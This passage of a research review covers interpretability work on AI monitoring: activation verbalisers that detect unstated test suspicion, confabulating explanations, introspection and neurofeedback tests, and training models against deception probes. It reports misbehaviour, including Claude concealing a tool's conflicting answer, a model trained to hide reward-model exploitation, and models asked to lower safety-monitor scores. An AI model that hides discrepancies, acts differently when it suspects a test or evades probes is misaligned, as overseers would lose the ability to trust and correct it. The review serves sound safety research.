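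The 4 per cent comes from two transcripts out of 50, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat it as a rough noise floor, so they count evaluations with rates above 5 per cent. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. A result of 26 per cent is clearly above that range, but 6 per cent is within it.

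The grader also counted fairly weak signs as awareness, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", though it did not count "Indian chemistry exam format". A model that has seen many programming problems in one format may recognise it without concluding anything about who is watching. Most of the 26 per cent may therefore be cases where the model recognised a format, while the sentence from the blackmail test is much closer to suspicion.

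### Where the words showed more

Written suspicion exceeded 5 per cent only on the blackmail test, and there it was more common than measured awareness. Sampling may be part of the reason, because Claude's responses ran to thousands of tokens and the suspicion occupied a small part of them. If 50 tokens out of 5,000 showed it, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. Reading every token would take a lot of computation, since each explanation can run to about 500 tokens.

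But sampling can't be the whole reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at tokens right next to the written suspicion, and the explanations for those tokens didn't mention it either. Someone who trusted the explanations over the text would have missed suspicions that Claude had stated openly. The layer might be the wrong one, or the verbaliser's few paragraphs might have covered other details that helped reconstruction more. Either way, an explanation that doesn't mention suspicion is weak evidence that there is none.

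### Testing a measure without an answer key

No one can directly verify whether Claude suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations that should change its suspicion and checked whether their measure changed too.

The comparison between evaluations and ordinary use was one of them, and steering was another. The researchers took the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matching prompt that didn't say so, and added it at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "being tested" raised measured awareness and steering the other way lowered it, even where Claude never wrote about a test.

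In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user's side of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question with four possible compounds became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help identifying the result. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results are consistent with the explanations revealing suspicion, but two of them would also be expected if the verbaliser only reported how much the text looks like a test. Evaluations look more like tests than real conversations do, and the rewriting removed just the features that make them look that way. This objection applies less to steering, but steering puts the idea of testing directly into the activations, so any verbaliser that can read them should mention it. Together, the manipulations support the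 conclusion that activations can contain something about being tested when the text doesn't, but they are weaker evidence that Claude acts on it.

Experiments on other models show that a test can affect behaviour without any detectable mention of it in the text. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained programming models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. The gap in type-hint use persisted, at 7.0 per cent in their main model and 65.3 per cent in a smaller one. Because they had trained this habit into the models, the result doesn't establish how often the effect occurs, only that it is possible.

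The practical question for Claude is whether it would have behaved differently without the suspicion. NLA explanations may be poor evidence about this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each right answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to see whether the mark had misled it. A language model then tried to tell from the explanations which errors the mark had caused. Its score stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were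 no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that a figure of 20 per cent does not mean Claude thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a test. The figure depends on how many tokens they sample, which they call an arbitrary choice. If each explanation had a 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag 22 per cent of transcripts and sampling 200 would flag 63 per cent, even though Claude was the same in both cases. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

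### The tool that answered 492

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation using a different method. In a test before release, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had disagreed. Claude had been told that the user could not see the tool's output, but also to report results accurately.

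The text alone doesn't show whether Claude misread the output, copied an answer it had already worked out, or decided to hide the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer in its reply. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where Claude wrote the answer. Because neither appeared earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

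To check this, they used *attribution graphs*. This method breaks activations into simpler components, called features, and estimates how much each one contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both features influenced the final answer, but the one for 91 influenced it more.

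The graph, which doesn't rely on the verbaliser, supports the account of where the answer came from, but it is much weaker evidence about deception. It would look similar, with 491 having more influence than 492, whether or not Claude meant to conceal the difference. The conclusion that Claude had no plan to deceive depends on earlier explanations containing no references to deception, and the blackmail test showed that explanations can omit things that are present in the model.

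Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at the end of the formula. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at that one token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change.

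The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it did not simply put the desired answer into Claude's activations. This is good evidence that the reconstructor connects words about rewards to something Claude uses, but weaker evidence that the original explanation was accurate, because the edited words might have had the same effect even if the verbaliser had only guessed. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

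### Invented details

Many claims in the explanations are about the text the model has just read, so anyone can check them, and a large share are wrong. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source, though the passage did not mention it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's study showing that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims about themes were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details.

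Such errors are called *confabulation*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues respond by trusting themes more than details, and by giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. This supports the finding on suspicion in one way, since "this looks like a test" is closer to a theme than to a detail. But they counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one of 50 explanations mentioned a test, so they didn't require the repetition they recommend.

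Better reconstruction does not stop NLAs from confabulating. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text, which contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of them. The researchers also trained their own NLAs for three open models. In these, a combined index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

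"Unsupported" here includes anything not stated or implied in the source text. A correct report of an unwritten suspicion would also count as unsupported, so the figures aren't error rates for claims about a model's state. They do show how often a verbaliser fabricates claims that can be checked against the text.

The same explanations were still informative. A language model that was given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how an explanation can be wrong in its details and still informative. The source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then as two other names. All three names are wrong, but they indicate that the text has just revealed someone's real name, which may be most of what the reconstructor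 needs.

The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. It is horizontal, and the explanation correctly describes it that way. If the reconstructor outputs "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same output has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation rules out half the possibilities but doesn't lower the average error.

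To reward such statements, Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trained it to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because the noisy copy may be about as close to "up" as to "right". They call this version Flow-NLA. It was about as informative as the standard kind and invented less:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | Flow-NLA |
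|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Zhang and Turner gave a stronger example of good reconstruction from false explanations. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, except that for the warm start they asked Claude for false statements about each text. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were wrong. Even in the normal NLA, the share of correct claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. The false explanations probably worked partly because, like the normal ones, they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained with only the final paragraph of the explanation, which is about that word, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

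These models are small, and the Opus 4.6 verbaliser is clearly more accurate, even though its FVE was only 0.61. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on Claude because they don't have its activations. But the comparison makes it hard to argue from a good FVE that an explanation is true.

The reconstructor also cannot reliably pick out individual false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a reconstructor compare each explanation with explanations of activations from other conversations. It picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made a single claim in an explanation false, and the reconstructor picked the original in only 60.2 per cent of 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from guessing. However, the experiment assumes that the original explanations were true. If they already contained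 several errors, one more might make little difference.

### Whose knowledge an explanation contains

A verbaliser is itself a language model with broad knowledge. When an activation encodes the words "Eiffel Tower", the verbaliser can mention Paris even if the model under study was not representing Paris at that moment.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt without extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, which makes it an early form of what researchers now call an *activation oracle*.

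On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same model also averaged 0.64 when it was given the text and the question without any activations. Li and colleagues also trained another model to recover the original text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions. A high score on such questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the input.

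For a stricter test, the researchers trained the model under study on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. Neither LIT nor Patchscopes could recover any of these facts, although the model had learned them. In another version, the people had realistic attributes, shuffled so that names no longer matched stereotypes. Both methods mostly failed here too, and their answers fitted the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned.

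They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the model under study. A faithful translation of the activations should then score zero, but LIT got between 12 and 45 per cent of the answers right. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses, but the invented answers could only have come from the verbaliser.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, whose verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes. The two rarely differ in what they know, so a mismatch of facts is less of a problem, but their similarity makes it harder to tell which of them suspects a test. Suppose Claude's activation in the blackmail test encodes only the story, with its impending shutdown and convenient affair. A copy of Claude that receives this activation might write that the story is a test because it reached that conclusion itself.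 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They expect this to happen less than when a model rereads a whole transcript, since a single activation contains less to reason from, but they describe that expectation as speculation.

Their auditing experiment raises a similar question. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The training included documents about a made-up Oxford study of those flaws. Automated investigators with an NLA, and without access to the training data, found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for those with other tools. This is a real success, checked against a known answer, but the verbaliser began as a copy of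 the altered model and so had also learned about the Oxford study. An investigator may not care whether the information came from the verbaliser or from the model it was describing, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing when it put chocolate in a recipe, one of the habits that reward models supposedly favoured.

There is some evidence that NLAs can reveal information that a model represents but can't report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of bloggers, the historical period of old books and the native language of essay writers. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either.

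### A signal that arrives as text

An explanation of an activation can contain invented details because a language model generated it. A probe's score can be wrong, but not in this way. Someone who turns to activations because a model's words are unreliable therefore ends up reading another model's words. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows that an explanation is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. They compare this with chain of thought, which a model also learns to produce alongside a process and which readers take as a report of that process.

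Asking a direct question increases the risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained activation oracles, which answer questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent. Asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so nothing in its prompt suggests an answer. That makes an unprompted mention of a test better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle, and it lets an NLA reveal causes that nobody suspected. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, starting well before the reply. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not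 the answer.

Training can also distort the wording of an explanation, as it can distort a chatbot's answers. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding verifiably true claims and penalising false ones. A verbaliser trained with this reward throughout made fewer false claims, mainly because it had become vaguer. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary verbaliser had placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the new one wrote of a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only briefly, at the end of training, made the checkable claims more accurate with much less loss of detail. But the judge could score only claims about the text and its likely continuation. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so this training did not directly reward or penalise what the verbaliser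 said about whether a model suspects a test.

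## Models asked to report or shift their own activations

Besides using verbalisers to describe a model's activations, researchers have asked models to report their own activations and to change them on request. The case for internal signals assumes that a model does not set its activations at will. If it could choose them as freely as its words, it could mislead a probe as easily as a reader. Researchers could often ask the model instead of using a probe if it could report its activations accurately.

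Psychologists call the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking *metacognition*. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this ability in language models and finds no consensus on what would count as metacognition or whether models have it. Much of the dispute is about whether a model could have passed a given test using the text alone.

### Neurofeedback for a language model

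In a neurofeedback experiment, researchers record a person's brain activity, reduce it to a single score and show them the score as it changes. Someone afraid of spiders might look at pictures of them and try to lower a fear score using any mental strategy.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used ETHICS, a dataset of first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. Sentences on the high side got the label 1 and the others got 0. The model saw a series of labelled sentences in its prompt (256 of them in the main control tests) and then did one of three tasks:

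- In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it wrote a new sentence whose activations should match a requested label.
- In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied a random sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards the requested label while processing it.

One of the directions came from a linear probe that classifies whether a sentence describes something moral. The others came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Most of these principal components have no obvious meaning.

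To measure control, the researchers used Cohen's d,

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores when the model is asked for label 1 and label 0, and s is the average standard deviation of the two sets. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.3, d is 2. If the request makes no difference, d is about 0.

Llama-3.1-8B predicted labels more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on high-variance directions than on low-variance ones, but it stayed well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Control also worked best on the moral direction. Effects were much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in the early layers. They generally grew with model size. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it sometimes pushed its score on the moral direction beyond the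 usual range.

Ji-An and colleagues concluded that a model can report and control only a small part of its activations, which they call its "metacognitive space". Control was imprecise even within this space. Prompts aimed at a high-variance direction usually shifted activations along that direction less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

### Whether the sentences give the answer away

A model might also learn these labels without any access to its activations. If most of the sentences marked 1 describe kindness and most of those marked 0 describe cruelty, anyone who reads them can guess the rule.

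In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this explanation in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, but one that no longer matched anything recognisable in the sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in predicting the new labels fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. The 70-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

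Ji-An and colleagues would also expect a model to fail on an arbitrary direction outside its small reportable space, so this result is weaker evidence against their claim than it first appears. Singh and colleagues' second test is stronger. They trained a classifier on the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them, and it predicted the labels for the highest-variance direction at least as well as the model did. A model can therefore do the reporting task without privileged access to its own processing, though the test doesn't prove that the models had no such access.

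Tests of control have the same problem, since a model that has guessed the rule can just write a kind or a cruel sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore used targets that nobody could infer from the prompt, and found no reliable control under this stricter condition.

### Ten models and a fixed sentence

A larger study from October 2026 separates skill at the task from access to activations. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested ten open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They used 42 scores, most of which have no obvious relation to the text. One, for example, measures how sharply the activations change direction from token to token. They scaled each score so that the median was 50 and the middle 98 per cent of sentences spanned 100 points.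 They told the model at the start to raise or lower its score, then showed it the score after every turn.

In the first experiment, five of the models wrote sentences to move either their own scores or another model's. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three had moved theirs by no more than one point. But the two successful models moved other models' scores by similar amounts.

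To make the comparison exact, the researchers used only pairs of different models to estimate each writer's skill and how easily each model's scores moved. Suppose the average effect was 5 points, a good writer added 10 and an easily moved model added 2. That writer should then move that model's scores by 17 points. If a model with both properties moved its own scores by 25 points, the extra 8 would suggest that it used its access to its activations. None of the five models had a statistically clear surplus.

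The second experiment used all ten models and removed the choice of words. The researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at each of 30 turns, so only the displayed scores could make a difference. They compared sessions that showed real scores with sessions that showed random ones:

D = (R_raise − C_raise) − (R_lower − C_lower),

where R is the average score with real feedback, C is the average with random feedback, and the subscript is the instruction. If the averages were 52 and 51 under the instruction to raise the score, and 50 and 50.5 under the instruction to lower it, D would be 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 points. Any effect of real feedback that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

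Three models had a clearly positive D, at 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Since the sentence never changed, the three models can't have produced these results by choosing suitable words. The instruction and feedback had a real but tiny effect on their activations.

Baldelli and colleagues then used scores from six safety monitors, which probe for deception and five other properties, on sentences the monitors flagged. None of the eight models they tested lowered the average score across the monitors as instructed. Qwen3.5-27B had a positive D of about one point, which came from raising the scores. No effect lasted when the models could reason in writing first.

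However, the monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. In these experiments, the surrounding conversation changed the signal much more than the model's attempts to control it did. Larger models might have more control. None of these tests changed the models' weights, which can also alter activations.

### Noticing an added concept

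In neurofeedback, researchers score whatever activations the model produces. In *concept injection*, they insert a known concept into the activations and test whether the model detects it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) applied this method to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, added the vector while it processed the question and its answer, and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before naming the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, gave these results:

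| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept vector, at the best layer and strength | Detected and named in about 20% of trials |
| No vector | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random vector, at a greater strength | Detected in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept vector, with a prompt that lets the model talk about any concept if it detects nothing | Detected and named in 18% of 50 trials |

The prompt in the last row tests whether the vector merely makes the model more likely to mention dust, so that it claims to detect something only as a way to bring dust up. With this prompt the model could mention dust without claiming to detect anything, but the rate hardly fell. The vectors also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

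The other released models also had almost no false alarms. Models that had only learned to predict text had many false alarms, as did some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. So the low false-alarm rate depends on how a model was trained.

The model missed most injections. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." If researchers injected a concept in 100 of 200 trials, then at Opus 4.1's rates the model would correctly report 20 injections and give 180 denials, 80 of them wrong. A positive report would be strong evidence of an injection, but a denial would lower the probability of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent.

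Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier activations when they aren't asked to introspect. He replaced the model's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply didn't have this effect. The model's account of its intention therefore depended partly on activations from before the reply, but the account was false because Lindsey had created the apparent intention.

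### Unusual, or tampered with?

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. A report must depend on internal states beyond what can be inferred from the input, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "my answer was a guess". Concept injection meets the first condition because the text is the same with and without the injected vector. They doubt it meets the second. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length. The program might detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own thinking.

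To look for such a shortcut, they added a condition in which they did not change the model's activations directly but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models seem to have detected something unusual but could not tell where it came from.

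This weakens the claim that models recognise interference with their activations, but their reports may still be related to their internal states. A prompt about an obsession with dust presumably makes the model's activations represent dust too, so a model that reports an injected thought about dust may describe its state correctly but mistake the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that really monitors its internal states could make this mistake. They also had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

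The small neurofeedback effects found with a fixed sentence hold up under the critique, because the choice of words can't explain them. The models' success at predicting labels, however, no longer counts as evidence that they can access their own activations. Lindsey's central result holds in a limited form. A general sense of irregularity could explain why Opus 4.1 reported an injection, but not how it named the concept. The name must have depended on the vector, though the concept may have led directly to the word without any monitoring.

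The second condition matters less than the first to someone who only wants to know what is in a model's activations, because a report that depends on the activations can be useful evidence even if the model doesn't represent itself as having them.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched the vector for that word. In every model, the match was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about". In most models, the match was stronger than for other unrelated words even after "don't think about".

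The effect may occur because the model is preparing to write about the word. Lindsey says his test shares this limitation with Ji-An and colleagues' control task. In Opus 4.1, however, the representation had faded to the ordinary level by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the text. The copied sentence therefore could not show that the instruction had changed the activations.

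This looks like much stronger control than Baldelli and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Lindsey named the concept in the prompt, while Baldelli and colleagues mostly asked for a change along directions that have no name. A model represents words it has just read, so naming the concept could account for some of the effect. The instruction itself must also contribute, because other sentences that mentioned the word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced weaker differences or none. The "don't think" result also fits Baldelli and colleagues' finding that no model lowered a monitor's score. They cite work by Kowalski and colleagues in which an instruction not to think of a concept only returned its representation to the level it has when the concept isn't mentioned.

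### The part of an activation that a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which part of an activation a model can talk about. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model writes now or later. For layer ℓ, they compute

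J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. Each entry of this matrix shows how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation changes slightly. Averaging over 1,000 texts leaves the effects that are not specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

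In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens prominently showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

They define the *J-space* as all the vectors that can be made by combining a small number of these word vectors, usually at most 25. It accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, and typically for 6 to 7 per cent of a single concept's vector. When they repeated the exchange using only the J-space part of such vectors, the new concept was among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they used only the other 93 per cent or so, adjusted to the same strength, this happened in 5 per cent of trials.

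Part of that difference follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The result still supports the idea that models can report only a small part of what they represent. It also gives a possible reason for the narrow limits that Ji-An and colleagues found. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, according to which the contents we can report are those that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, a matter that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take up in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

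Instructions to the model also changed what the lens showed. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" topped the lens's list in several layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens showed "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept less prominent than telling the model to think about it, but more prominent than giving no instruction.

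In some safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Removing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. This suggests that the model acts on its suspicion that it is being tested, though removing a representation could also disturb other processes. Explanations from a verbaliser do not provide this kind of evidence.

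The question a model is asked can change what the lens shows. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the information both times but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

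### Asking a model how it feels

This matters for studies that ask a model about its mood. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' self-ratings with probe readings for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They use these names for patterns in activations and behaviour, and take no position on whether models have feelings.

They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and held 100 ten-turn conversations with each. To build the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer neutral questions as a happy speaker and as a sad one, then took the scaled difference between its average activations in the two roles. After each reply, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by their token probabilities. They did not keep the question or the rating in the conversation.

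The probes passed two checks. When the researchers steered a model along a probe's direction, an outside judge recognised the intended mood in the text with 63 to 97 per cent accuracy. When they told a model to reply as happily as possible, for example, its reply scored higher on the probe than one written under the opposite instruction. This held in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically clear in 31.

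The researchers measured each probe's score over the reply before the question, and again when the model began its rating. Where the probe and the rating were clearly related, the earlier score explained on average 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings and the later score 13.6 per cent. Over the ten turns, probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose.

Asking the model for a rating shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. Asking about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. A rating therefore describes, at best, the model's state after the question, which may differ greatly from the state the researcher wanted to measure.

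Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings do depend on these activations, but only loosely. Only nine of the 32 ratings were most strongly related to the probe for their own state, and with four probes, chance would give eight. Ratings of the model's own mood were also related almost as strongly to its ratings of the user's mood as to its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did not match ratings to the right probes any better.

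These probes may capture the mood a text expresses rather than a state of the model. Martorell and Bianchi cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in a text. Even so, a rating that hardly tracks the mood of the model's own last reply is a poor measure of its state.

### How independent a signal and a self-report are

When a signal and a self-report agree, they count as two pieces of evidence only if each could have been wrong without the other. A probe at the first token of an answer reads the activations that the model is about to use to compute that answer, so it may partly detect the rating itself, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. A reading taken before the question is more independent, but for moods it agrees too little with the rating for either to confirm the other.

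Disagreement between a model's words and its activations is also hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to say what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether it had detected one and had it complete "The answer is". Martorell and Bianchi cite research on such injections in which the activations showed detection even though the model denied it in writing, so a denial is weak evidence against a signal.

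In the models tested so far, activations are much harder to control deliberately than words. With the text held constant, the clearest deliberate change in Baldelli and colleagues' main test was 1.8 points out of 100. But activations can change a great deal unintentionally, as the monitors' drift and the effect of an ordinary question show. Researchers who compare a signal with a self-report should therefore measure the signal before asking for the report, and at the same point in every conversation.

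## What happens to a probe when a model is trained against it

In the neurofeedback experiments, which kept the models' weights fixed, models could hardly shift their activations on request. Training changes the weights, and rewarding a model for scoring low on a deception probe will favour any change that lowers the score, whether or not it makes the model more honest.

A probe may stop being a reliable monitor when a model is trained against it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) relates this risk to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

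Suppose a model tells 100 lies a day and a probe catches 80 of them. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe catches only five a day. The model may now tell about six lies, with the probe still catching 80 per cent, or it may still tell 100, with the probe catching 5 per cent. The count is the same in both cases, so a lower count no longer implies a more honest model. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the lies without the probe.

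### Training Qwen3-14B to be honest

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-14B more honest using probes as the only measure of honesty. The probes were trained on prompted lies and honest replies from *Liars' Bench*. They read layers 20 to 35 and gave each token of a reply a score z, which was positive if the token seemed to come from a dishonest reply.

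Training lasted 30 steps. At each step the model answered 16 prompts, and the algorithm adjusted its weights to reduce

L = L_probe + 16 × L_KL.

With one probe per layer, each layer's probe loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z) over all tokens, where z is a token's score. A token's loss is 1.5 at a score of 0.5, 0.6 at −0.4, and zero at −1 or below. The probe loss therefore stops lowering a token's score once that score is clearly on the honest side.

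The other term keeps the model close to its original. The researchers had saved the original model's replies to ordinary requests, and at each token of these they compared the two models' probabilities for the next word:

L_KL = average of Σ p_original(w) ln [p_original(w) / p_new(w)],

where w runs over the vocabulary. This is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model gave two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the new one gives each 0.5, it is 0.08, which adds about 1.3 to the total loss after multiplication by 16. A change that lowers the probe loss by less than that would not be worth making.

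After each step, the researchers trained the probes further on the changed model's activations, using the same labelled texts as before.

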